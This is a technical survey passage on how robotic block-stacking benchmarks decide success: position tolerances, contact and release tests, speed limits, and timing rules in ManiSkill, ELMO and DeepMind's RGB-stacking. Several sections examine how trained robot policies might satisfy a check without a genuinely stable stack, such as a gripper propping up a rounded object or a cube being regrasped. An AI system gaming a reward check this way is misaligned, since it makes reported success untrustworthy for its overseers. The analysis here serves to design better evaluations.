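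*Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a stricter version for taller stacks. One chosen cube must be within 3 cm of a target high above the table, and the robot's hand must be at least 10 cm from the target. The check ignores the other cubes, but the robot needs them to support the chosen cube. If the cubes are more than 3 cm wide, a tower one cube short leaves the chosen cube too low to pass. The paper's best method reached 95.5% success with six cubes and a reward only for the final result, though it needed a curriculum that gradually added cubes.

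A perfectly aligned cube can still be badly placed if the robot hasn't let go of it. In the real-arm trial from *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, all the cubes reached their target positions in 8 of 10 runs, but the robot finished and released both towers in only 5. Scoring by position alone would have reported 80% success instead of 50%.

### Sound stacks that a tight limit rejects

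A check can also make the opposite error and reject an off-centre cube that is secure. In FrankaCubeStack, a cube offset by 2.5 cm along one edge fails the check, but its centre is 1 cm inside the lower cube's edge, and the table would have to tilt by more than 20 degrees to topple it. The check accepts only about a quarter of the offsets at which the upper cube would rest on the lower one. Some of the rejected stacks only just balance, but many are secure.

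*ELMO*'s check can accept stacks that would tip and reject stable ones when the lower cube is turned relative to the table. It limits the offset to 2.5 cm, half a cube's width, along each of the table's axes. If the lower cube is square to the table, the accepted region coincides with the cube's top face and matches the tipping rule. But the cubes start out turned by up to 45 degrees in either direction, and the accepted region doesn't turn with them.

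If the lower cube is turned by 45 degrees, an upper cube that is 2.4 cm off along both table axes passes the position test, even though its centre is almost 0.9 cm past the lower cube's edge. An upper cube that is 2.6 cm off along only one axis fails, although its centre is about 0.7 cm inside the nearest edges. Averaged over all orientations of the lower cube, the upper cube would stay up at about 88% of the accepted offsets. At the remaining offsets, as in StackCube, it can pass only if something holds it up or the check succeeds before it falls. *ELMO*'s open-gripper and ten-frame conditions make both harder.

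The table compares how well these offset limits match the tipping rule for an upper cube that lies flat, based only on the cube's horizontal position.

| Check | Area of accepted offsets | Share of accepted offsets at which the cube rests | Share of resting offsets that the check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackCube, as coded | 34.8 cm² | 46% | 100% |
| StackCube, as described | 12.6 cm² | 100% | 79% |
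| FrankaCubeStack | 12.6 cm² | 100% | 26% |
| *ELMO*, lower cube square to the table | 25 cm² | 100% | 100% |
| *ELMO*, lower cube turned 45 degrees | 25 cm² | 83% | 83% |

The mismatch caused by rotation is easy to remove. The code can measure the offset along the lower cube's edges, as Popov and colleagues did with their bricks, and compare each component with half the cube's width. This check accepts only the offsets at which the upper cube rests on the lower one, and it accepts all of them.

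A designer who wants a safety margin can subtract a few millimetres from the limit. For a 4 cm lower cube, a margin of 5 mm on every side leaves a 3 cm square, or 56% of the top face, so the check would reject 44% of the offsets at which a cube would stay up. Under a sparse reward, those stacks would receive the same reward as a cube knocked onto the floor. The margin may still be useful if another cube has to go on top, because small offsets can add up in a taller pile.

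## DeepMind's RGB-stacking: three definitions of success for irregular shapes

A position check works well for cubes because a neat stack of two cubes always has the same height. With less regular objects, the right height depends on which side each object lies on, and the part of the lower object that can carry weight may not be above its centre. A tolerance that suits cubes can therefore reject a sound stack or accept a pile that something else is holding up.

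Lee and colleagues built RGB-stacking, a DeepMind benchmark for stacking objects of many shapes. Most earlier robots had stacked cubes or similar blocks, which they could pick up and put down in much the same way every time. According to *Introducing RGB-Stacking as a new benchmark for vision-based robotic manipulation* (2021), people see balancing a stick on a log and putting a pebble on a stone as similar actions, but most robots struggle to handle more than one such task.

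The benchmark has 152 objects, which any laboratory can make on a 3D printer. A program designs each one by deforming a cube. It can give the cube more sides, taper it, slant it or stretch it, and many objects combine two of these changes.

Three objects lie in a basket with a 25 cm square floor and sloping sides. The robot has 20 seconds to put the red object on the blue one, while the green one gets in the way. Lee and colleagues test every policy on the same five sets of objects, which they call triplets:

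- **Triplet 1:** the red object has slanted sides, so the gripper has to close on the right pair of faces. The blue one has little room on top and rolls easily.
- **Triplet 2:** the blue object has sloping sides. If a slope faces up, the robot has to tip the object over first, often by pushing it with the red one.
- **Triplet 3:** the red object is a bar 15 cm long, which has to balance on a slanted blue object.
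- **Triplet 4:** both objects are rectangular blocks. This is the easy one, and the main difficulty is lining up their centres.
- **Triplet 5:** the red object has ten faces and is nearly a cylinder, so it can roll off.

People found the task hard too. Lee and colleagues hired four people from outside the research team to control the simulated arm with game pads. These operators succeeded in 46.6% of attempts, averaged over the triplets.

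The task runs on real arms and in a MuJoCo simulation of them. Lee and colleagues define success one way for the real arm, another way for the simulation, and a third way in the reward that trains the first policies. In the formulas below, *h* is the height of the red object's centre above the blue object's centre, and *d* is the horizontal distance between the two centres.

### The check on the real robot

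On the real arm, the red object counts as stacked when

*h* > 2.5 cm, *d* < 3 cm and *f* < 30

where *f* is the finger reading, which runs from 0 (fully open) to 255 (fully closed). In slides for a 2022 seminar, Lee and colleagues put this more simply: the red object's centre of mass is above the blue one's, and the gripper is open.

The software estimates each object's position from three cameras. It finds the largest patch of the object's colour in each image, takes the patch's centre, and combines the views to estimate a point in space. This gives no orientation, and nothing in the setup measures whether two objects are touching. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for rewards that track progress, which usually need scene information available only in a simulator.

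The check therefore has to use position as a proxy for support. Two objects of similar height standing side by side fail because *h* is close to zero. The finger condition rules out an ordinary grip, since fingers that far apart can't hold an object of normal width.

Lee and colleagues set no upper limit on *h* because they wanted one formula for all their shapes, and the red bar in Triplet 3 might stand on its end. Its centre would then be 7.5 cm above its base, far higher than if it lay flat.

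Some leaning bars pass this check. Suppose a bar 15 cm long and 3 cm thick stands on the basket floor and leans against a 4 cm blue cube, at 70 degrees to the floor. Ordinary friction would keep it there. Its centre is about 5.6 cm above the cube's centre and 2.3 cm to one side, so it passes once the gripper is open.

This placement is inferred from the formula alone. A policy would have trouble producing it deliberately, because the gripper always points straight down and a bar picked up from the floor stays roughly horizontal.

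### The check in simulation

In simulation, the red object counts as stacked when all of these hold:

- *d* is at most 5 cm
- *h* is at least 2 cm
- the red object touches the blue one
- the red object touches neither the robot nor the basket.

The position limits are looser here because the check relies mainly on the contact flags. If the red object is at rest and touches neither the robot nor the basket, only the other two objects can be holding it up. Lee and colleagues say this also removes the need to check how far the gripper is open.

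DeepMind's released simulation code, *rgb stacking*, includes this check. According to a comment in the code, the test for robot contact is there "to ensure the robot is holding the objects in place". This should evidently read "is not holding", since the code returns 0 when the red object touches the robot.

The check would reject the leaning bar because its foot is on the basket floor. It would also reject the stack if the gripper were propping up the red object. But it only covers what the red object touches, so a stack could pass while the arm is steadying the blue one.

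The simulation's check also ignores the green object. Suppose all three objects are 4 cm cubes, with the blue and green ones side by side. The red cube sits almost centered on the green one and overlaps the blue one's edge by 1 mm. Then *h* is 4 cm, *d* is 3.9 cm and the red cube touches the blue one, so the simulation reports success for a stack on the wrong object. The real-robot check would reject it because *d* is above 3 cm.

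Nobody appears to have reported a policy that does this. The training reward is for bringing the red object towards the spot above the blue one, so training is unlikely to teach a policy to aim for the green one. It could still happen by accident when the two lower objects are touching. Requiring that the red object not touch the green one would rule this out, but it would also reject a sound stack in which the red object brushes against the green one.

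### The reward used for training

The first policies learned from a shaped reward with five stages, each scored between 0 and 1. At every step, the code finds the highest stage with a score above 0.1, adds that score to the number of stages below it, and divides the sum by five.

| Stage | What earns it | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Moving the hand to the red object and closing the fingers | 0 to 0.2 |
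| Lift | Raising the red object between 5.5 and 10 cm while gripping it | 0.22 to 0.4 |
| Hover | Bringing the red object near a point 4 cm above the blue one's centre | 0.42 to 0.6 |
| Stack | Having the red object within 3 cm sideways and 1 cm vertically of that point | 0.8 |
| Leave | Keeping the stack and moving the gripper to about 10 cm above the red object | 0.82 to 1 |

The stack stage is a success check in its own right. According to the text of the paper, it requires

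*d* ≤ 3 cm and |*h* − 4 cm| ≤ 1 cm

but the printed equation is different. It gives no reward if *h* + 4 cm is greater than 1 cm, so the red object would have to be at least 3 cm *below* the blue one. A policy trained on that version would earn the stacking reward for putting the blue object on the red one. The released code follows the text and measures how far *h* is from 4 cm in either direction. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the trained policies did put red on blue.

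The 4 cm figure assumes that both objects are 4 cm tall. According to a comment in the code, the test only suits objects that have the same height whichever way they lie, and for other shapes it restricts which orientations can earn the reward. For example, a 15 cm bar standing on end on a 4 cm cube has *h* = 9.5 cm, so this test would reject it, although both of the other checks could accept it. A designer may be happy with this restriction during training, since a bar on its end falls over easily.

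The stack stage as described has no condition on the gripper. An arm that holds the red object in the right place gets 0.8 per step, and the extra 0.2 for leaving is the only direct incentive to let go. The released code is stricter and gives no stacking reward while the gripper's sensor detects a grasp. The arm then earns at most 0.6 while holding the object, so letting go immediately raises its reward if the object stays in place.

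The hover stage also has a gap, because the printed formula depends only on the red object's distance to the target point and doesn't require the object to be off the floor. If two 4 cm cubes lie side by side, the red one is about 5.7 cm from the target, which gives a hover score of 0.70 and a reward of 0.54 per step, more than the maximum for the lift stage. The released code closes this gap by requiring the red object's centre to be about 5 cm above the basket floor before giving any reward for hovering.

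Rewarding adjacency would probably have slowed training rather than ruined it, since the reward still increases as the cube rises towards the target. There is no sign that the policies got stuck beside the target, since the teachers trained with this reward succeeded in 79.3% of simulated attempts on the five triplets.

### Success rates on the real arms

These teachers learned with exact object positions, which a real robot doesn't have. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second policy, still in simulation, to imitate the teachers using camera images and readings of the arm's own position. They then ran this second policy, which they call the sim-to-real policy, on the real arms without further training.

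They then recorded 85,213 attempts by one such policy on the real arms and used the recordings to train improved policies. Their best method, CRR-IMP, estimates how much reward will follow each recorded action and imitates the better actions more strongly. The reward was now 1 for every step that passed the real-robot check and 0 otherwise, so the same check was used for both training and evaluation.

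For comparison, the team wrote a scripted controller. It uses the tracked positions of the red and blue objects, but not their shape or orientation, and goes through fixed steps: grasp, lift, move across, lower and open the gripper.

An attempt counts as a success only if a stack exists in the last frame. Each policy made 200 attempts per triplet on the real arms. The figures for the learned policies are averages over several training runs.

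| Policy | Triplet 1 | Triplet 2 | Triplet 3 | Triplet 4 | Triplet 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 36.3% | 23.0% | 34.4% | 84.9% | 77.6% | 51.2% |
| Sim-to-real | 72.8% | 48.8% | 61.0% | 85.1% | 71.9% | 67.9% |
| CRR-IMP | 87.3% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 81.6% |

The script does well on Triplets 4 and 5, where picking the object up and putting it down is often enough. It does badly on the other three, which need a particular grasp, a flip or careful balancing.

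Comparing the simulated and real results doesn't show how much the choice of check affects these numbers. The sim-to-real policies succeeded in about 72% of simulated attempts and 85% of real ones on Triplet 4, and in about 85% of simulated attempts and 72% of real ones on Triplet 5. The two settings use different checks, but they also differ in how objects slide and how much their starting orientations vary. Separating these effects would require scoring the same simulated attempts with both checks.

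### Propping up the rounded object

A propped object did appear in a test of a trained policy. After the main evaluation, Lee and colleagues moved the objects into awkward positions to see how the best CRR-IMP policy would respond.

In one of these tests, the blue object of Triplet 5 lay on the sloping side of the basket. The red object is almost round, so it would have rolled off if the arm had let go and moved away. The policy often kept the gripper close to the red object after stacking it, "sometimes (but not always) even supporting it with the gripper" until the attempt ended. Lee and colleagues add that stacking there would otherwise have been impossible.

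The real-robot check can accept this pose. All three conditions hold if the red object is in the right region and the fingers are open, even if the side of a finger is stopping the object from rolling. The policy could only command the gripper to open or close, so a hand supporting an object without gripping it would normally be fully open, with a reading near 0. The simulation check would reject the same pose because the red object is touching the robot.

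Judging success in the last frame doesn't help here, because the policy kept supporting the object until the end. If anything, the rule favors policies that keep the arm in place.

The paper doesn't report the finger reading or whether these attempts counted as successes. If the fingers had closed around the object, the attempt would have failed the check. So we know that a trained policy propped the object up and that a propped object passes the formula when the gripper is open, but we don't know whether the policy received reward for these attempts.

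Lee and colleagues present the behaviour as a sign of how easily the red object rolls away, and they don't call it an exploit. Their view is reasonable, because they had placed the objects so that no free-standing stack was possible, and it is sensible to keep a round object from rolling off a slope.

But it also looks like what we would expect from a policy that has learned to satisfy the check. The formula for CRR-IMP's reward doesn't test for contact with the gripper. Dropping the red object and leaving it on the floor received a reward of 0. If the recordings included attempts in which an open gripper held the object in place, each of those steps received a reward of 1, and the method would have learned to imitate them.

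The earlier training in simulation could also have encouraged propping. In the staged reward, an object in the right place earns 0.8 even if the gripper is touching it. If the object would roll off without support, the arm can earn 0.8 at every remaining step by propping it up, but loses the stack and the 0.2 bonus if it moves away. The grasp condition in the released code doesn't change this, because a finger resting against an object isn't a grasp. So the arm may already have learned to prop objects up before the real-robot check became the reward.

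On balance, this is the best candidate for an observed exploit of a stacking check, because a trained policy did it on a real arm and the formula would probably have rewarded it. The paper doesn't report the reward, so the exploit is not quite confirmed.

It is also hard to tell how common propping was, because Lee and colleagues describe these tests as anecdotal and give no counts. The success rate on Triplet 5 rose from 72.0% for the policy that made the recordings to 88.8% for CRR-IMP, the largest gain on any triplet. Propping could have contributed, but Triplets 2 and 3 improved by about 15 percentage points each with no reported propping, so propping isn't needed to explain the gain on Triplet 5.

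Two results are also good evidence that most successes on Triplet 5 don't depend on a prop. The scripted controller opens its fingers and lifts the gripper away at the end, and it still succeeded in 77.6% of attempts. In simulation, where a propped object counts as a failure, the sim-to-real policies reached about 85% success.

Without contact sensors, the real-robot check couldn't test whether the objects were touching. But it didn't have to let the gripper stay so close to the red object. The gripper's position is always available and the cameras track the red object, so the code could have required a minimum distance between them. At the arm's top speed of 7 cm per second, moving 10 cm away takes about 1.4 of the 20 seconds available.

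### Stacks that stand but don't count

The same tests also showed the opposite problem. In Triplet 4, the blue block is large enough for the red one to rest securely far from its centre. The policy usually put the red block near the centre, but when the block ended up off-centre, the policy did not move to correct it.

The real-robot check rejects a stack like this when *d* is 3 cm or more. If the blue block is 10 cm long, for example, the red block stays balanced with its centre up to 5 cm from the middle, so the check rejects every stable position in the outer 2 cm at each end. The simulation check allows 5 cm and would accept nearly all of these positions.

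Whether these are false negatives depends on the task. Lee and colleagues define a successful stack as one in which the centres line up within some limits, and their illustration of the check shows an off-centre object as a failure, so the check is right by their definition. If the aim is only to have one object resting on another, the check rejects sound stacks.

CRR-IMP failed in 11.7% of attempts on Triplet 4, so off-centre stacks could have affected its reported success rate there by at most about 12 percentage points. The actual effect is smaller, because some of those failures must have been dropped blocks or missed grasps.

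It is a little surprising that the policy didn't correct off-centre stacks, because moving the block to the middle would have earned reward for the rest of the attempt. This is possibly because CRR-IMP learned from recordings and could only imitate corrections that appeared in them. If the earlier policy rarely fixed an off-centre stack, the recordings would have contained few examples.

The 3 cm limit is hard to relax on the real robot because it partly compensates for the missing contact flag. With a 5 cm limit and no contact test, the real-robot check would also accept the red cube that sits on the green one. A limit that depends on the size of the blue object would suit Triplet 4 better, but the software would then need the object's orientation, which the cameras don't provide.

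### Requiring the gripper to leave

Later work on the same robots added a distance condition. In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023) trained policies on the five triplets using only data from real arms. Their first policies learned by trial and error over about 330,000 attempts on ten robots. The team then trained larger policies on the recordings of those attempts, ran them on the arms for another 70,000 attempts, and trained once more on all the data.

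An attempt counted as a success only if its last frame met a condition called *stack-leave*. The red object must be on the blue one, within a small tolerance, and the point midway between the fingertips must be at least 10 cm from the red object's centre of mass. This condition reuses the stack and leave stages of the earlier training reward.

This check rejects a stack if the gripper is still holding the round object of Triplet 5 in place, because the gripper is then much closer than 10 cm. The final policy still succeeded in 98% of attempts on that triplet and 96% on average across the five triplets, with at least 95% on each. It therefore can't have been propping up the round object at the end of more than about 2% of attempts on Triplet 5.

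This doesn't show what the policy would do if someone put the blue object on a slope, as Lee and colleagues did. Lampe and colleagues don't mention propping. Their policy did learn to deal with one awkward starting position in Triplet 2 without help. It moved the blue object against the edge of the basket and pushed carefully until the object flipped onto a better side. Readings from the wrist and joint force sensors made this much easier. After the first round of training on recordings, success on Triplet 2 was 78% with them and 43% without.

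Lampe and colleagues compare their 96% with the 82% that Lee and colleagues reported for CRR-IMP, but the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. The newer success condition is stricter about the gripper, which makes the improvement more impressive. However, the older setup ended an attempt when the wrist sensor measured more than 2 N sideways or 2.5 N vertically, while the newer one allowed up to 20 N. The higher limit gives the robot more ways to recover from a bad start.

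*Replay across Experiments* (2023), which reuses data from earlier training runs, also reports the stack-leave condition for this benchmark. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) uses the simulated version. It calculates rewards from the objects' exact positions and adds extra rewards for stacks of three and for pyramids.

The table applies the rules to the placements above. It assumes that the stack part of stack-leave uses the same limits as the training stage, and that the green and blue cubes in the fifth row are the same height. The training column uses the stack stage as the paper describes it, without the grasp condition in the released code.

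| Placement | Real-robot check | Simulation check | Training: stack stage | Stack-leave | Seen in a trained policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round object propped up by an open gripper | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Block resting securely 4 cm off-centre | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Yes, but with no distance given |
| Object in the right place, still in the gripper | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Not reported |
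| Long bar leaning on the blue cube from the floor | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Not reported |
| Red cube on the green one, just touching the blue one | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Not reported |
| Long bar standing on end on the blue cube | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Not reported |

Stack-leave rejects every bad placement in the table, but it also rejects the off-centre block and the upright bar, which can both stand unaided.

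The check can still pass while the gripper steadies the red object, if that object is long. The ends of the bar in Triplet 3 are 7.5 cm from its centre. When the gripper is fully open, each fingertip is about 4 cm from the midpoint between them. One fingertip could therefore press down on the end of a badly balanced bar while the midpoint was more than 11 cm from the bar's centre, and the check would pass. This follows from the geometry, but there is no report of a policy doing it. Measuring the distance to the nearest part of the object instead of its centre would prevent this, but the software would need to know the bar's orientation.

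Touch sensing can also indicate whether an object will stay up. *Estimation of Extrinsic Contact Patch for Stable Placement* (Ota, Jha and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot stacking objects with complex shapes can infer whether a placement is stable from touch readings as the held object gently meets the one below. A robot could use this before letting go, when a camera-based check can only compare positions.

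## Release, stillness and the moment at which success is measured

Code can test whether a robot has let go of a block by checking for a grasp, measuring how far the gripper has opened, or measuring how far the hand has moved away. Many checks also limit the block's speed. Every evaluation needs a rule for when the check has to pass.

### How a simulator detects a grasp

ManiSkill runs on the simulator SAPIEN. SAPIEN's documentation page *Contact* says that each point in the contact list has an impulse (force multiplied by time). Dividing the impulse by the length of the time step gives the average force, so the code can calculate how hard each finger presses on a cube.

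ManiSkill's code for its Panda arm is usually described as counting a cube as grasped when both fingers press on it with at least 0.5 N each, roughly in the direction in which they close. The StackCube file calls this test but doesn't include the figures, so anyone relying on them may want to check their own copy of the code.

Requiring both fingers to touch the cube keeps a grasp check from counting a finger that only brushes it on the way in. But a release condition passes whenever no grasp is detected, so a robot still pressing on the cube with one finger, however hard, counts as having let go.

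The test can also miss a gentle two-finger hold. To hold up a 0.63 N cube, each finger has to support about 0.31 N. With a friction coefficient of 1, the total force at each finger can be as low as 0.44 N, which is below the threshold. Most grippers squeeze much harder than this, and a policy would need fine control to carry a cube so lightly, but steadying a badly placed cube takes less force than holding one up.

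Raising the force threshold makes a grasp check stricter but a release check more lenient. *DexEngine* (2026), which turns recordings of people into robot data, uses a threshold of 1 N to confirm that a hand is lifting an object. In a release check, the same threshold would count more held objects as released than a lower one would.

The result of a release check also depends on the kind of sensor it uses. Genesis' *Contact Sensors* describes a sensor that reports the total contact force on one part of the robot, such as a finger, but not what is touching that part. If an empty gripper closes after placing a block, its fingers press on each other, and a test based only on these readings would report a grasp and reject a sound stack.

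With two arms, the release check must also specify which hand to test against which object. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_stack_cube*, the right arm moves a green cube to a target and the left arm puts a blue cube on it. The code tests the left hand only for a grasp on the blue cube and the right hand only for a grasp on the green one. The left hand could let go of the blue cube, grip the green one beneath it, and still pass. Testing both hands against both cubes would catch this case.

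### Opening the gripper and moving it away

*ELMO* and the real-robot check in RGB-stacking test how far the gripper has opened. If the required opening is wider than the block, this rules out even a gentle grip, but an open finger can still prop the block up from the side.

A stricter check requires the hand to retreat. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that the stacking task in the DeepMind Control Suite requires a box to be at the target and the hand to be at least 10 cm away, so the hand can't be touching a small box.

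The table compares the three tests for a small block, assuming that the opening limit is wider than the block.

| What the hand is doing | No grasp detected | Gripper opened | Hand 10 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the block gently with two fingers | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Supporting an overhang with closed fingers | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Leaning one open finger on the block | Passes | Passes | Fails |
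| Hovering beside a sound stack, fingers open | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The no-grasp test accepts the most cases and the retreat test the fewest. Only support from an open finger has been seen in a trained policy, in RGB-stacking; the other two kinds of support are inferred from the rules. The drawback of the retreat test, shown in the last row, is that it rejects a sound stack until the hand has moved away.

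The delay between finishing a stack and registering success can decide whether an attempt counts. In *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), a coding agent had placed the last of three blocks, let go and raised the hand, but the simulator still reported no success after 385 of the 400 permitted actions. It registered success only ten actions later, when the arm returned to its starting pose. With a limit of 390 actions, the same stack would have counted as a failure.

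*RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate robots, notes that an agent cannot tell whether a block is supported or still held by the robot until the agent has released the block and looked again.

### StackCube's speed limits

In addition to the no-grasp test, StackCube requires the red cube to be nearly still. Its centre may move at no more than 0.01 m/s, and the cube may turn at no more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. The function in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.utils.structs.actor* checks both speeds at a single instant. StackCube's rotation limit is five times the function's default of 0.1 radians per second.

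A comment in ManiSkill's task code explains why the limit on rotation speed is loose. The GPU version of the simulator is unstable and reports a high rotation speed for a cube that is "not really rotating", so a tighter limit could reject cubes that are lying still.

The 0.01 m/s limit on linear speed rules out many of the cases that a contact flag would rule out elsewhere. A cube in free fall exceeds the limit after about a thousandth of a second, so a cube dropped from 5 mm above the green one fails the check almost as soon as it leaves the hand.

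Toppling starts more slowly. If the code runs the check every 0.05 seconds, a cube rotating at 0.5 radians per second turns by 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees, between checks. If the cube's centre is directly above the edge it is tipping over, the centre is 2 cm from that edge and moves at 0.01 m/s. The cube therefore reaches the speed limit and the rotation limit at the same time, so loosening the rotation limit further would make no difference to a cube that tips this way.

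A toppling cube also speeds up, so it doesn't stay under the limits for long. Consider a rigid cube of width *w*, released at rest with its centre a small distance *e* past the edge. For small angles, its tilt after time *t* is

θ = (2*e*/*w*)(cosh λ*t* − 1), with λ = √(6*g*/5*w*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 4 cm cube, λ is about 17 per second. If the centre is 1 mm past the edge, the cube exceeds 0.5 radians per second after 0.03 seconds. If it is 0.1 mm past the edge, this takes 0.14 seconds, so the cube could pass two or three checks. The default limit of 0.1 would shorten these times to about 0.007 and 0.06 seconds. StackCube's looser limit therefore lets a toppling cube pass for at most about two extra checks.

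A cube would stay under the limit for half a second only if its centre were within about 0.0002 mm of the edge. Contacts in a real simulator are slightly soft, so the exact figures will differ. But if a cube sits still for half a second and then topples, probably either something was holding it up, such as a finger that has since moved, or something knocked it.

ManiSkill's two-arm task has no stillness condition. If the left hand lets go of a cube whose centre is 1 cm past the edge, the cube stays within the position limits for about 0.05 seconds as it tips. One check could run during that time and pass. Nobody appears to have reported a policy that exploits this.

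### Any step, the last step or a hold

ManiSkill records two success rates. *Success once* counts episodes in which the check passed at any step, and *success at end* counts those in which it passed at the final step. To measure both, the evaluation continues each episode after the first success.

ManiSkill's documentation calls success once "the only metric that matters" for policies that learn from demonstrations, and says research usually reports it. RLinf's *RL with ManiSkill Benchmark*, a guide to training robot policies, recommends success once for monitoring reinforcement learning. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) scores StackCube this way, counting an attempt as successful if the check passes at any point before the step limit.

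The choice of when to measure success matters for a cube that meets every other condition for half a second and then falls. A StackCube episode has 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds if each step lasts 0.05 seconds.

| When the check has to pass | Score for a cube that balances for half a second |
|---|---|
| At any step | Success |
| At any step, and the episode then ends | Success, and the simulation never reaches the fall |
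| At the last step | Failure, unless the half-second includes the last step |
| For ten consecutive frames | Success if a frame lasts less than 0.05 seconds |
| For two seconds | Failure |

A last-step rule accepts a cube that is about to fall if the robot places it just before the episode ends. It also rejects a stack that stood for two seconds before the arm knocked it over. That rejection seems right for StackCube, because ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* describes the goal as letting go of the cube "without it falling", and success once doesn't measure whether the cube falls later.

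Luo and colleagues count a stack as successful only if their check passes for the final three control steps. This rules out a cube that happens to pass through the right place at the last moment, but three steps are too few to detect a cube that a finger is propping up.

Letting the episode continue also tests whether the robot can leave a finished stack alone. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) treats this as a harder test and doesn't end the episode when the cubes reach their goal. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* also judges the last step, but once the check passes, its code leaves *hold still* as the only option. This is a sensible way to protect the stack, but it means the final score can't show whether the controller would otherwise have knocked it over.

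### Fallen, knocked over or picked up again

In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) report both rates for StackCube. They trained policies with three different rewards, using the same learning method and training budget, then tested them on 128 episodes. The baseline was ManiSkill's own shaped reward. The second reward came from Text2Reward, and the third from timed conditions that a model extracted from a video, such as reaching the goal and then staying still.

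| Reward used in training | Success once | Success at end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill's shaped reward | 73% | 52% | 21 points |
| Text2Reward | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| Video2STL | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

With ManiSkill's reward, about 27 of the 128 episodes passed the check at some point but failed it at the end. They made up almost three in ten of the episodes that ever passed. A paper that reported only the success-once rate would have counted them as successes.

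The main results don't separate cubes that fell from cubes that the robot knocked over. The robot could also have grasped the cube again without moving it, or the simulator could have reported a false rotation at the last step. False rotation can't explain much of the gap, because all three policies used the same check and two of them lost only 2 or 3 points.

Regrasping is plausible because ManiSkill's shaped reward barely penalises it. A finished stack earns 8 points per step. A cube held still in the right place earns 6 points for position, half a point for stillness and about a quarter of a point for the gripper's opening, since a 4 cm cube keeps an 8 cm gripper half open. Closing the fingers again therefore lowers the reward by only about 1.25 points per step, whereas knocking the cube onto the table lowers it by at least 6 until the arm picks the cube up again.

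Training may be another cause. ManiSkill can reset an episode as soon as the task succeeds, and a policy trained with that setting gets no data from after a success, so it can't learn to move away carefully. But if all three policies were trained this way, the setting alone can't explain the gap, since only one of them lost many stacks.

The data needed to tell these cases apart is easy to collect. StackCube's code already returns separate flags for position, stillness and grasp. If the position and grasp flags are both true at the end, the robot has picked the cube up again or never moved away. If the cube is no longer in position, the contact list shows whether the arm touched either cube after the last successful step. If it didn't, the cube fell by itself.

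A cube that falls when a supporting finger moves away would look like one that the finger knocked over. ManiSkill can save and restore the positions and speeds of objects, so an evaluator could return to the first successful step, remove the robot and rerun the physics. If the cube falls in this replay, the stack was never stable. If it stays up, the robot must have disturbed it later.

Atasever and colleagues traced one set of falls to its cause, in a task where the robot stands a peg on its end. ManiSkill's check for this task accepts an upright peg even if the robot is still holding it. The conditions from the video were stricter and required the robot to let go, but they counted the peg as upright up to a tilt of 15.9 degrees, and it tips over at 11.8 degrees. The robot could therefore meet the conditions by releasing the peg at an angle from which it would fall. The trained policy often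 let go too early, and its success rate was 59% when success counted at any step but only 5% when it was measured at the end.

### Waiting, and pushing the stack

Required waits vary a lot. *ELMO* requires ten frames, and *Flexible and Efficient Long-Range Planning Through Curious Exploration* requires two seconds. In a real-robot test from *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026), a Rubik's cube on a blue block had to stay stable after release for the whole observation period.

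For a small cube, the wait needn't be long. By the formula above, a 4 cm cube with its centre 0.1 mm past the edge tilts about 40 degrees in a third of a second. Even at 0.01 mm past the edge, it tilts that far in less than half a second. The time grows with the square root of the cube's width, so a 16 cm cube needs twice as long. Objects that roll or slide slowly may need longer still.

The wait should start only once the hand is clear, because if a finger is holding the cube up, waiting ten seconds is no better than waiting briefly. A retreat condition provides part of the wait automatically. A cube 1 mm past the edge tips most of the way over in about a quarter of a second, and a hand would have to average more than 40 cm per second to get 10 cm away in that time.

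Waiting shows that a stack stands, but a cube whose centre of mass is 1 mm inside the edge of its support will stand indefinitely and still fall at a slight touch. A push would reveal this instability. None of the stacking checks described so far includes a push, although ManiSkill has a function that applies a chosen force to an object's centre of mass.

Suppose the upper cube's centre is a distance *m* inside the edge. A steady sideways force *F* towards that edge starts to tip the cube when

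*F* > *Wm*/(*w*/2)

where *W* is the cube's weight. For a 4 cm cube weighing 0.63 N, a margin of 1 mm gives a limit of about 0.03 N. A push of 0.3 N would tip any cube with a margin below about 1 cm, provided that friction stopped it from sliding first. The force has to last long enough to carry the cube's centre past the edge, since a push lasting a single physics step would hardly move it.

A push would show how secure a stack is, but for cubes the code can get the same information by comparing the horizontal offset with the edge length. A push would be more useful for irregular objects, because the code wouldn't need to know the shape of the support region.

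## Towers of three or more blocks

A tower can fall even if every block in it would, on its own, rest safely on the one below. The two-block tipping rule accounts for the weight of only one upper block, but in a tower each block carries everything above it.

### How small offsets add up

Suppose every block is *w* wide and sits a distance *d* to the right of the block beneath it. Pick any block and count the *k* blocks above it. Their centres are *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on, up to *kd*, to the right of its own centre. Their joint centre of mass is at the average of these distances:

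(*d* + 2*d* + … + *kd*)/*k* = *d*(*k* + 1)/2

The chosen block can hold them up only if this point is above its top face, so

*d*(*k* + 1)/2 ≤ *w*/2

This condition is hardest to satisfy at the bottom, where *k* is largest. In a tower of *n* blocks, the bottom block carries *n* − 1 others, so the whole tower stands only if *nd* ≤ *w*.

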